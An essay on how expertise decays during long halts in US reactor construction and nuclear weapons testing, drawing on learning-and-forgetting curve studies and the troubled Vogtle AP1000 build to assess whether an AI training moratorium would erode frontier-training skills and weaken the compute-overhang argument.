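# Loss of expertise after long halts in nuclear construction and weapons design, and what it suggests about an AI moratorium

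## The two nuclear halts and the question they raise for AI

The United States has twice stopped a demanding kind of nuclear work for decades. Its utilities started almost no new reactors between the late 1970s and the early 2010s, and its weapons laboratories have carried out no explosive nuclear tests since September 1992. The drawings, computer codes and test data mostly survived both halts, but the people who had done the work retired or moved to other jobs. When builders returned to reactors and weapons plants had to remake old parts, some of what those people knew had been lost. How much was lost, and how much of the later trouble this explains, is still debatable.

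An AI moratorium would be an enforced halt, probably for years, to some or all frontier training, the development of the most capable AI models of the day. If the skills of building reactors and designing warheads faded while nobody practised them, the skill of training frontier models might fade too, and that would change what happens when a moratorium ends.

### Knowledge that documents do not hold

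The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins from the remark that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot explain how. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. Polanyi accepted that close study can make some of this knowledge explicit, as when an observer films a skilled worker and identifies the separate movements. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every part must still find the knack of combining them.

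Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. In their account, reprinted as a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody can, so impersonal means alone are not enough to store it or pass it on. Some of it is merely unwritten, and a careful organisation could record it before its staff leave, but some may be impossible to write down, in which case people can pass it on only by working together.

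Explicit knowledge that many people have copies of cannot be lost when work stops, short of a social catastrophe. According to MacKenzie, tacit knowledge can be lost when skilled people stop practising and get worse, or when they retire without successors. It cannot then be recovered by copying, because no set of instructions is sufficient, and relearning it may be no easier than learning it was the first time.

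In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) called the end point of this loss of expertise in nuclear weapons design "uninvention". They suggested that after a gap of perhaps two generations, designers would have to reinvent the bomb rather than rebuild it. They acknowledged that these designers would still know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make, and could borrow skills from neighbouring fields such as civil nuclear power.

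### Collins and the laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a small study of laser builders, is the standard demonstration that such knowledge exists and matters even in a well-documented field. It followed a new carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

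In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and he interviewed their staff in depth. He later did the same at five laboratories in North America. Nobody he spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried and much had been written by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how he traced, someone moved to another laboratory for a time. He also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the device, and both failed.

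Collins later gave an example, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), of how a builder could follow the circuit diagram and still fail. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor wired to its top electrode. The diagram showed the wire as a line of no particular length, so a builder who worked from it naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. That lead was so long that its inductance (its resistance to a rapid change in current) was too high, and the laser would not fire. A builder who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted in a metal frame close to the electrode, and built the same frame. The visitor did not need to know why the frame was there, and at first the hosts might not have known either.

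Not knowing which details mattered could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this could not manage it. Yet Collins reports that a second British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both sets worked perfectly well.

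The study has limits. Collins called the field untypical, since it was new and its builders could not have picked up the relevant skills as apprentices. Some of the silence in the journals was also due to deliberate secrecy rather than the limits of language. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contained enough to show that its authors had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. And once somebody had noticed the lead length, it could be described in a sentence. A good deal of tacit knowledge is probably unwritten because nobody has yet found out that it needs writing down.

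Still, every one of Collins's learners had a working laboratory to telephone. After a halt of thirty years there may be nobody to ring.

### The halt in reactor building

American utilities ordered 259 reactors in all, and by 2003 they had cancelled 124 of them, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a yearbook of the federal Energy Information Administration. The industry's own body gives several reasons for the collapse: World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* names cheaper gas, frequent construction delays in the 1970s and 1980s, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. There was no federal ban on new reactors, though California and some other states restricted them by law. The main dates are these:

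- **1977–1978.** The World Nuclear Association puts the last construction start in 1977. EIA dates the last construction permit, among the reactors still running in 2012, to 1978, for the Shearon Harris plant.
- **1985.** The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, stopped work on its half-built Watts Bar Unit 2. It had begun the unit in 1973, and it stopped, as EIA records, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety regulator, found weaknesses in its nuclear programme.
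- **Early 1996.** The regulator gave Watts Bar Unit 1 its full-power licence, according to NRC's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Reactivation*.
- **2007.** TVA went back to Unit 2, which came online in 2016.
- **About 2009.** Contractors began preparing the ground for two new reactors, Units 3 and 4, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2012 ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia* reported that this work had already gone on for more than three years.
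- **9 February 2012.** The NRC approved the Vogtle units, the first reactors to get construction approval in over thirty years. The plan was to have them running in 2016 and 2017 for $14 billion, and the project missed both the dates and the price by a wide margin.
- **2013.** The World Nuclear Association counts this as the year in which new construction starts resumed.

The halt lasted about thirty-five years measured by construction starts, but it was much shorter if any reactor construction counts. Crews were finishing Watts Bar 1 until the mid-1990s, and TVA resumed work on Watts Bar 2 eleven years after the first unit got its licence. A worker who helped to complete a plant in 1995 could still have been in mid-career when Vogtle began. But that worker would have been finishing a reactor laid out in 1973, and almost nobody of working age had started one, which involves licensing a new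 design, pouring foundations and ordering major components. Vogtle did not lead to a steady run of new projects either. NRC (2026) described the approval of TerraPower's plant in Wyoming in March 2026 as the first for commercial reactor construction in ten years.

### The halt in weapons testing and design

The weapons halt began after Divider, an underground test that Los Alamos National Laboratory fired in Nevada on 23 September 1992. It was the 1,054th American nuclear test and the last before a moratorium that followed a similar Soviet announcement. *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021) collects the memories of four women who worked on the tests. "Most of us thought the moratorium would last a year," said Wendee Brunish, whose job was to keep radiation underground. Los Alamos went on planning tests and kept one on its schedule for years. People who expect to be back at work next year have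 little reason to write down what they know. By 2021, very few of those who had worked directly on testing remained at the laboratory.

Design and production stopped at around the same time. In a 2018 talk to the American Physical Society, the physicist Roy Schwitters said that the newest type of weapon in the stockpile had entered service in 1988 and that the Rocky Flats plant had closed permanently in 1992. The plant had made most of the stockpile's pits, the plutonium cores of a weapon's first stage. In 1995 the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains and assesses the existing warheads without nuclear explosive tests.

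That programme is one large difference between the two halts. The US government chose to stop testing, then paid the laboratories to stay competent without it. Reactor building stopped because customers stopped buying, and the construction industry, in the World Nuclear Association's phrase, "went into the doldrums for two decades". An AI moratorium would resemble the weapons case in that governments would choose it, but it is unclear whether anyone would pay to keep the skills alive.

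### What people went on practising

Neither halt was total. Over three decades, American utilities began building almost no reactors, but they still had 104 in operation in 2012 and had become much better at running them. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. The average across American reactors rose from 64.5% in 1978, according to EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2011*, to about 91% in 2010, according to a preliminary EIA figure. Greater skill may not fully explain the rise, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a general decline in nuclear competence.

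The weapons laboratories also stayed busy. Schwitters describes how staff assess the stockpile every year, take sample warheads apart to inspect them, replace components that wear out and refurbish whole weapon types. Joyce Guzik, one of the last physicists to train on live tests, told Grant that the work after 1992 was to look after about seven types of weapon. Many of the testers moved to this work. They already knew its main tools, computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments, because the laboratories had long used both alongside live tests.

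The designers no longer designed a new weapon, exploded it and found out whether they had been right. Merri Wood-Schultz, lead designer on six tests, said that testing had given "a solid bottom line" and that nobody had to ask a manager whether the work was good. Without that check, small changes became frightening. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) wrote that even a decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing warhead could alarm its design team, who were no longer sure that the weapon would work.

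Both industries kept operating and maintaining what they had, but got little practice at building or designing anything new. A ban on frontier training alone would have a similar effect in AI. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers, and perhaps training small ones, but nobody would practise the largest training runs.

### The overhang argument

Decay of know-how bears most directly on the overhang argument against pausing AI, which holds that a pause would gain little time and make the eventual restart more dangerous. Progress at the frontier depends on chips, ideas for better algorithms, and people who can combine the two in a training run. A moratorium on training would stop the runs, but unless its terms were very broad, factories could keep making better chips and researchers could keep testing ideas at small scale. The overhang is the unused stock of chips and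 ideas that would build up as a result. Suppose that the computing power a leading developer can afford for one run doubles every year. After a four-year halt, the first new run could use sixteen times as much as the last run before it. Developers would make in one step an advance that would otherwise have taken four, and the rest of the world would lose the intermediate models from which it might have learned what was coming.

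The argument depends on there being somebody, on the day the halt ends, who can use the stock. Sixteen times the computing power is worth that much only to a team that can keep a run of that size going. If the people who could do it have left and nobody has trained successors, the first runs will go badly, and developers will draw the overhang down over years of relearning instead of in a single jump. Those years would also give some of the warning that the jump would have taken away. This weakens the overhang argument without defeating it, since plentiful computing power may make up for clumsy use, and a short halt may cost hardly any skill at all. (Other replies, such as the proposal to restrict chips as well as training, do not rely on decay.)

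To apply the nuclear cases to AI, we therefore need to know which skills were lost, how quickly they were lost, and how much money and time it takes to rebuild them. The kind of skill matters because a welder's experience and a designer's judgement have different counterparts in an AI company, or none. Speed matters because the loss of a skill over thirty years is poor evidence about a five-year moratorium. Rebuilding matters because a gap that a new team could close in six months would barely slow the jump.

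## How quickly organisations forget when production stops

Economists have measured the loss of industrial skill mostly in aircraft plants and shipyards, where firms build the same large object many times and record the hours spent on each. They start from a pattern T. P. Wright noticed in 1936, that the labour, materials and overheads needed for an aeroplane fell as a factory's total output rose. Engineers came to call this the 20 percent learning curve, meaning that each doubling of cumulative output cuts the input needed per unit by 20%. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call it a learning curve. Output and cost can move together for reasons other than learning.

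### The learning and forgetting equations

The usual form of the learning curve is

cost = a · K^(−b)

Cost here is the money or labour hours needed to make the next unit. K is accumulated experience, which in the simplest version is the number of units made so far. The constant a is the unit cost when K = 1, which is roughly the cost of the first unit. The exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Engineers usually state the slope as a progress ratio, the fraction of the old cost that remains after experience doubles. The two are related by b = −log₂(progress ratio), so Wright's 20% saving is a progress ratio of 80% and gives b ≈ 0.32.

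In this version K can only grow. A yard that built 100 ships and then shut for thirty years would be exactly as good on the day it reopened. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dropped that assumption and let experience wear away:

K(t) = r · K(t−1) + output(t−1)

K(t) is the experience a firm has at the start of period t, usually a month, and output(t−1) is the number of units it made in the previous period. The retention rate r is the share of old experience that still counts after one period. If r is 1, the firm loses nothing and the equation becomes the ordinary learning curve, while if r is 0, only the previous period's output counts. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) uses the same equation with different letters.

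With r below 1, a firm with steady output eventually stops improving, because each period's new experience only replaces what it has lost. Experience settles at output divided by (1 − r). A firm that makes ten units a year and retains 90% of its experience each year will settle at 100 units, however long it operates. If it then stops production, K shrinks by 10% a year.

Researchers estimate r by finding the values of a, b and r that best reproduce a firm's actual hours per unit. To separate learning from forgetting, they need output that rises and falls. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the example of a smooth military production run, which might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting just as well as a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. The evidence therefore comes from a few cases in which production fluctuated sharply.

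### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were standard cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Argote and colleagues compared several of the yards and concluded that experience depreciated rapidly, so cumulative output greatly overstated how much experience a yard retained. César Hidalgo, a physicist quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at a loss of 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard would retain between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year without output. Argote and colleagues also tested whether hiring and firing explained the changes in productivity and found no significant effect.

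The earlier finding that a shipyard could forget nearly everything in a year is hard to believe, particularly if staff turnover was not the reason. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used a new dataset built from original records in the National Archives, which were detailed enough to allow for changes in the mix of ships and to test other shapes of learning curve. It estimated much less forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, at which an idle yard would still lose half its experience in one to two years. Thompson's own summary is the better guide to what he concluded, but on either reading, most of the forgetting in the earlier study disappeared with better records.

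### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard had unusually good data. Lockheed gave him its direct labour hours for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. It built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, but he left out the last twelve because their figures were incomplete. The airline business was in turmoil for much of that time, and yearly output swung between 4 and 42 planes.

Hours per plane fell, as the learning curve predicts, until plane 112, in the fifth year of production. That plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then rose to a peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, even though the company's experience, as usually measured by cumulative output, was still growing.

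Benkard tried several other explanations. Lockheed's machinists went on strike for three months in 1977, but output was already so low that the strike hardly affected the schedule. If the company had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have been highest when output was lowest, but they peaked when output did. Adding r to the equation worked far better, removing more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve had left unexplained and accounting for both the fall in hours and the later rise. Benkard's preferred estimate of r is 0.96 a month, which means that 61% of the company's experience remained after a year.

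That figure already includes a correction for a change in the product. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Benkard allowed for only part of the experience with one model to carry over to the other, and estimated that share at about 70%. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than a standard L-1011 would have. When he assumed instead that all of the experience carried over, his estimate of r dropped to 0.952, or about 55% retained a year, because some unfamiliarity with the new model was then counted as forgetting.

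The yearly shares and half-lives in this table follow from the monthly rates by arithmetic.

| Estimate | Retained after a month | Retained after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships (Hidalgo's figures) | 0.75–0.85 | 3–14% | 2–4 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships (Hidalgo's figures) | 0.94–0.97 | 48–69% | 11–23 months |
| Thompson, Liberty ships (lowest forgetting he thought plausible) | 1.00 | 100% | never |
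| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% | 17 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the spread probably comes from staff turnover, which differs between firms. Lockheed's contract with its machinists gave senior workers what the union called bumping rights. When a job opened up, the company had to fill it from inside where it could, then fill the resulting vacancy the same way, so one opening could move as many as ten people. During layoffs, senior workers displaced junior ones. Every change in output therefore put many workers into jobs they had not been doing, and Benkard thinks this helps to explain why the company lost experience so fast. A firm with a different contract might have had a higher r for the same aeroplane.

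Changes in the product have a similar effect. If a yard switches from a plain cargo ship to a more complicated variant, its hours per ship will rise because the ship is harder to build, and an analyst who treats all the ships as identical will mistake the rise for forgetting. Thompson could control for this better than the earlier study could, which may be why his estimates are so much lower.

Researchers also rarely know everything that went into each unit. A yard that buys better cranes will need fewer hours per ship even if its workers have learnt nothing. An analyst with no figures for the cranes will attribute the saving to experience, and errors in measuring how fast a firm learnt will also distort the estimate of how fast it forgot. Benkard's figures leave out the L-1011's wings and tail, which Lockheed bought from subcontractors, and he found very little data on capital and materials,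 but he did establish that the amount of subcontracting stayed the same throughout.

Practice may account for only part of the improvement seen in production. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed the fall in the cost of American military production during the Second World War about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued over time anyway. Thompson's review of the field, *Learning by Doing* (2010), found that when productivity kept growing for a long time, something besides repetition was generally contributing. In American reactor construction, costs rose even as the industry gained experience. If practice produced only half of an improvement, a halt in practice puts at most that half at risk.

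Strikes offer a partial check because they stop the work without dispersing the workers. *is forgetting a problem*, an article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes work by the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski on the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Two of the three had analysed the MD-80's costs while working inside its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They found that costs soon returned to normal after a strike, and concluded that organisational forgetting mattered less than earlier studies had suggested. This is still consistent with Benkard's emphasis on layoffs, since strikers return to the same jobs while many laid-off workers never return.

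Together, the studies make a monthly loss of 15% or more look implausible, but anything from zero to about 5% remains possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 units of experience and a progress ratio of 80%, retains 90% of its experience each year, and stops production. After two years its experience, K, is 100 × 0.9², or 81. The constant a cancels out when we compare new cost with old, so unit cost is (81/100)^(−0.32), or about 1.07, times its old level. After thirty years K has fallen to about 4.2 and unit cost is about 2.8 times its old level. The firm's first unit cost about 4.4 times as much as its hundredth, so the thirty-year halt has undone roughly half of the saving the firm had made.

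Now suppose that 20 of the 100 units are explicit knowledge, in drawings and manuals that never decay. After thirty years, about 3.4 of the other 80 units remain, so K is about 23.4 and unit cost is only about 1.6 times its old level. Unit cost can never exceed about 1.7 times that level, however long the halt lasts.

The last column below repeats the first calculation with Benkard's much lower retention rate, while keeping the 80% progress ratio.

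| Length of halt | 90% retained a year | The same, with 20 units explicit | Benkard's rate, 61% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 1.18 | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 1.40 | 1.27 | 4.8 |
| 30 years | 2.8 | 1.6 | 113 |

The predicted cost of a halt depends heavily on r. If a firm retains 90% of its knowledge each year, a two-year halt raises costs only slightly, but at Benkard's rate it raises them by more than a third. The lower entries in the last column cannot be right, because a cost 113 times the old level is far higher than the cost of the firm's first unit. The equation puts no upper limit on cost, and at Benkard's rate the predicted cost passes that of the first unit between the ninth and tenth years. The remaining knowledge must stop decaying at a constant rate before then, but no study has found when.

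The column with explicit knowledge probably overstates the value of documents, because it keeps that value at 20 units even after the people who had done the job have left. If documents are useful mainly to people who already have the tacit knowledge, as Collins's laser study suggests, their value falls as those people leave, and the true figure is between 1.6 and 2.8.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of recovery. If the firm in the first column resumes production after thirty years and makes ten units a year, its unit cost falls to about 1.9 times the old level after one year and 1.3 times after five. A firm that receives one order every few years would recover much more slowly, because it would keep forgetting between orders.

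### Five ways to lose a skill

A single retention rate lumps together at least five different kinds of loss:

- Skilled people retire, and nobody has worked beside them for long enough to take over.
- A team breaks up. Its members may still be working somewhere, but each of them has only part of the job, and they no longer solve problems together.
- A supplier closes or changes its business. The skill that disappears was in another company, and the firm that depended on it may not have known what the supplier did.
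- Records go missing, or nobody made any because the thing seemed too obvious to write down.
- The people who stay get out of practice.

Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, are among the few who have tried to separate the loss of skill when people leave from the decline in skill among those who remain. Using records of ambulance companies and their staff, they found that the decline among those who remained was sizeable. A laboratory experiment gives some idea of how individuals forget. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid 35 people to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus for four to eight hours, then brought them back up to 114 days later. How much they had forgotten depended on how much they had learnt and how long they had been away, which together explained 71% of the variation between them. How quickly someone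 had learnt made no difference.

The published values of r mostly reflect turnover and lack of practice, because both occur when a working factory slows down. Benkard could not tell how much each contributed. His estimate also reflects the breaking up of teams, to the extent that bumping separated people from colleagues they were used to.

The equation describes the other routes poorly. A constant r puts the largest losses at the beginning, but a firm that did most of its hiring in one decade will lose few people to retirement for twenty years and then lose most of them within ten. The loss of a supplier or a drawing is sudden, and it may do no harm until somebody needs the part. None of this could have shown up at Lockheed, where the factory was still open, suppliers were delivering and engineers had their drawings.

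The remedies also differ. Regular exercises can keep existing staff in practice, but they will not help after those staff retire unless new people have taken part. Benkard suggests that a firm may be able to slow its forgetting, for instance by keeping workers on when there is too little work, or by arranging to rehire those it lays off. A retention rate therefore depends partly on how much someone is willing to pay to preserve expertise, as the US government does through stockpile stewardship.

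### From months to decades

No study in this literature observed a long gap. Lockheed's L-1011 line stayed open even in its worst year, when it built four planes. The estimates come from changes in output and staffing over months or a few years. Applying them to a thirty-year halt assumes that forgetting continues at the same rate for about ten times as long as anyone has measured. They are better evidence about a pause of two or three years, which is closer to the length of many proposed AI moratoriums.

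This literature may not describe typical industries. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises. All three depend heavily on labour, have fairly high staff turnover and improve mainly as individual workers get better at their tasks. In chemical plants and semiconductor factories, by contrast, much of the improvement comes from engineers adjusting the process. Those adjustments may last longer, since many become machine settings.

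Relearning may also be faster than learning was the first time. In the equation, a firm whose experience has fallen from 100 units to 4 is in the same position as a firm that has just made its fourth unit. In practice, the first firm knows that the product can be made, may still own the tools, and can often find a few people who remember parts of the work. The quick return to normal after strikes is weak evidence for faster relearning, because the gap was short and the staff were the same. MacKenzie thought that relearning after a complete loss might be no easier than the original learning. A thirty-year halt could fall anywhere between these two cases.

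Finally, the equation represents every loss of skill as a higher cost per unit. That is reasonable for an airliner, where a less experienced worker takes longer to fit the same panel. It is less reasonable when one missing detail can keep the product from working at all, as with the lasers that would not fire because their builders had put the capacitor on the bench.

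## What was missing when construction began at Vogtle

Crews at Vogtle took longer than planned on ordinary work, and small errors held up much larger jobs. The reinforcing steel for Unit 3's foundation did not match the design in its licence. Electricians ran hundreds of cables too close together, and others spent thousands of hours moving them.

Vogtle's two new reactors stand beside two older ones in Georgia. Georgia Power owns 45.7% of the new pair, and its sister company Southern Nuclear holds the licence. The new reactors are AP1000s, a Westinghouse pressurised-water design that nobody had built in the United States before. Two South Carolina utilities were building another pair at V.C. Summer with the same contractors and nearly identical plans, so evidence about that project is also relevant to Vogtle.

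Much of the evidence comes from people whose job was to find problems. William Jacobs, an engineer who had helped build and start up seven nuclear plants, monitored Vogtle for the Georgia Public Service Commission, which decides what Georgia Power may charge its customers. NRC inspectors checked the work against the licence. Georgia Power's own expert witnesses, however, were there to persuade the commission that customers should pay for much of the overrun.

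### Seven years late

Unit 3 was originally due to begin commercial operation on 1 April 2016 and Unit 4 on 1 April 2017, according to *Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr., Ph.D* (Roetger and Jacobs, 2021). Roetger led the commission staff's monitoring team. Unit 3 began operating commercially in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, each a little over seven years late.

Published costs vary widely, mainly because they include different things.

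| Date | Cost of both units | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 plan | $14 billion | Probably construction and financing |
| Late 2018 forecast | $17.1 billion | Construction, without financing |
| Late 2021 forecast | $19.5 billion | Construction, after deducting a payment from Toshiba |
| Late 2021 forecast | $23.2 billion | Construction, before deducting that payment |
| At completion | $36 billion | Construction and financing |

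ENR's *William Jacobs Provides Key Insights on Critical Vogtle Project* also gives the early price as more than $14 billion. That figure probably included financing, because even at the end of 2016 Georgia Power forecast a capital cost of $5.44 billion for its share, which implies about $12 billion for the whole project. The 2018 figure comes from testimony reported by Power Magazine, and the 2021 figures come from Roetger and Jacobs. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, had guaranteed the contract and contributed $3.68 billion. The final figure is from Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors*, a commentary by Don Grace, who monitored construction for the state from 2017 to 2024. If the first and last figures cover the same things, the cost rose to about 2.6 times the plan. Some of that increase is interest that built up during the delay.

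### Changes of contractor

Westinghouse and Shaw, a construction company, began the work as a consortium. Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I) then replaced Shaw, and by 2015 it was on bad terms with Westinghouse, largely over money. Westinghouse bought CB&I's nuclear business and brought in another builder, Fluor, but the project remained behind schedule. According to ENR, the state's monitors estimated that construction was roughly 36% complete at the end of September 2016, with output far below forecast and falling since August.

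Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy on 29 March 2017 (Holt, 2017). Southern Nuclear took control of the Vogtle site in April and later made Bechtel its main construction contractor, while Westinghouse stayed on as designer. At the end of 2017 the Georgia commission let the project continue, with new target dates of November 2021 and November 2022 for the two reactors.

The South Carolina owners abandoned their project on 31 July 2017, even though Toshiba had committed $2.2 billion to it, according to Utility Dive. The lead owner put the project at over 64% complete in World Nuclear News' *Summer plant construction progress continues*, but a press report on ConstructConnect described the reactors as one-third complete. The higher figure may include design and purchasing as well as construction.

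After a visit to South Carolina's half-built reactors in September 2024, the state's Department of Administration listed what restarting construction would require. The list included new suppliers, a survey of available labour, and help from Southern Company, which had the completed design and construction information from Vogtle, in Georgia.

### An unfinished design

Westinghouse was still finalising the standard AP1000 design when construction began. *Direct Testimony of Joseph A. Miller Jr. and Michael Skaggs*, written for Georgia Power, says that the industry saw this overlap as a way to save time, although it raised the risk of rework. *Electric customers beware* (2011), by the campaign group NC WARN, excerpts state testimony from December 2011 that already listed the unfinished drawings as a concern. Six months later, according to NC WARN's *Persistent and new problems at Vogtle nuclear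 project* (2012), the consortium had still not shown that it could produce complete design packages on schedule.

The best description of the problem comes from an assessment of V.C. Summer. In August 2015 the project's owners, acting through a law firm, hired Bechtel to find out why it was in trouble. Bechtel's team spent about six weeks on site, read 353 documents, attended 70 meetings and interviewed 35 people. Bechtel reported its findings in the *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016), which stayed confidential until the state's governor released it in September 2017.

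Westinghouse had declared its detailed design complete in April 2015, but Bechtel found that the two contractors still had 15 to 18 months of design work to do. Westinghouse's claim left out the instruments and controls, as well as about 1,400 unfinished documents that it had set aside as "engineering debt". More than 1,000 holds on drawings remained. Builders could not use many of the drawings they did have, because the design was "often not constructible". The reinforcing bars were so complicated, and their spacing tolerances so tight, that fabricators had to keep asking for changes.

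The project lacked the ability to produce drawings that a crew could build from, and to correct them quickly when the crew could not. Before the halt, several engineering and construction firms had this ability because they were working on many reactors at once. Miller and Skaggs add that under the old licensing rules, engineers stationed at the construction site could settle many problems themselves. The new rules gave them much less freedom, and few of them had built a reactor before.

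The industry still had experienced people. Bechtel's fourteen team members and reviewers averaged more than 20 years each on nuclear construction projects. Michael Skaggs had worked on both reactors at Watts Bar and later sat on review boards for Vogtle and V.C. Summer. Jacobs had been a start-up manager. Such people could tell an owner what was wrong, but there may not have been enough of them to staff every drawing office and work crew.

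The owners at V.C. Summer also had little capacity to supervise. South Carolina Electric & Gas, the lead owner, had 17 people in its engineering group to oversee about 790 at Westinghouse and CB&I. Among its top recommendations, Bechtel advised the owners to set up their own project management organisation and add people who had experience designing, buying for and building large plants. Bechtel had a commercial interest in this business, and it relied heavily on what others told it because the owners had blacked out the financial terms of the contract. But the counts of missing drawings and open problems came from the project's own records.

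### How one fault stops other work

In February 2012 the NRC gave Vogtle a combined licence covering construction and operation, which the older process had licensed separately. In return, the company had to show that the finished plant matched the approved design and passed a fixed list of inspections, tests and analyses. At V.C. Summer the list had 873 items for each reactor. By autumn 2015 the contractors had completed 13 of them.

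Under this system, a fault typically leads to the following steps:

1. A worker or inspector finds that a part does not match its drawing, or that nobody can build what the drawing shows. Someone files a report, and the affected work may have to stop.
2. Engineers decide whether to accept the part as it is, repair it or replace it.
3. Licensing staff check whether that decision changes anything the licence fixes. The company can approve some departures itself, but for others it must ask the NRC to amend the licence.
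4. A crew does any rework, inspectors check it, and engineers correct the drawings and records.
5. Crews whose work depends on the part either wait or move to jobs planned for later, where they may get in somebody else's way.

The foundation of Vogtle Unit 3 went through most of these steps. On 7 May 2012, inspectors found that the instructions for its reinforcing steel did not correctly reflect the approved design, according to NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3*. They rated the fault as having very low safety significance. According to NRC records from the same period, the fault did not impair the foundation's intended function, and the company had not shown that it followed a systematic process for design changes.

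Southern Nuclear's *Basemat Reinforcement Design Fully Meets the UFSAR* records that in June the company promised either to prove that a revised design met the licence or to seek an amendment. The company applied for an amendment on 18 January 2013, more than eight months after the inspectors' finding. The request concerned the code for anchoring one kind of steel bar, but Southern Nuclear's *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)* (2013) linked it to pouring the concrete on which the reactor building would stand. Pavey (2012), a reporter for the *Augusta Chronicle*, wrote that regulators had found a similar problem at V.C. Summer.

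Vogtle had too few people who knew which details the licence had made binding and could keep every change consistent with them. Engineers in the 1970s and 1980s had managed design changes under different rules, but nobody had yet built a reactor under a combined licence. Much of this skill was therefore new, so the halt could not have destroyed it. But the halt may have left too few engineers with enough practice in nuclear construction to adapt quickly.

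Each fault also takes time from people who are needed elsewhere. At V.C. Summer, unfinished drawings led to mistakes. The engineers who ruled on faults were often the ones who should have been finishing the design, which delayed the remaining drawings. Between May and September 2015, CB&I received 161 requests for design changes for every 149 that its engineers closed. On 24 September, the two contractors had 660 open reports of parts or work that did not meet requirements.

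Miller and Skaggs distinguish a "ripple", in which a delay affects tasks that depend on the delayed work, from a "ricochet", in which it affects apparently unrelated tasks. In their example, a design change makes a piece of equipment heavier, so it needs a larger crane. Waiting for the crane is a ripple. The ricochet happens when the crane arrives and managers have to reschedule other lifts and clear the crane's path of workers who have nothing to do with the equipment.

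Even finished parts could cause problems. Bechtel found that equipment was arriving early while construction was behind schedule. The suppliers had written storage and maintenance instructions for a normal wait, so the contractors had to ask for new ones. Nobody yet knew whether any of the equipment had deteriorated or whether its warranties still applied.

### Modules from a new factory

The AP1000 was supposed to be quicker to build because factories would make large sections, called modules, for crews to assemble on site. In 2008 Shaw announced a module factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Two years later an audit stopped critical work there, according to ENR's *Witness to the Origins of a Huge Nuclear Construction Flop*, which tells the story of Christopher Hartz, then a quality manager at Shaw. The testimony that NC WARN excerpted in 2012 still described significant problems with quality,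 materials and fabrication, and a production rate below what was required. ENR's *Project Undeliverable* attributes the troubles at V.C. Summer to both the unprepared factory and the unfinished design.

Some faulty parts got past the checks at the factory. In 2013, NRC inspectors found that one section of a module for Vogtle's auxiliary building did not match the approved design. They judged this to have very low safety significance too. NRC records also include a case of faulty embed plates, steel plates set into concrete so that builders can attach things to it. Builders had not yet installed these plates.

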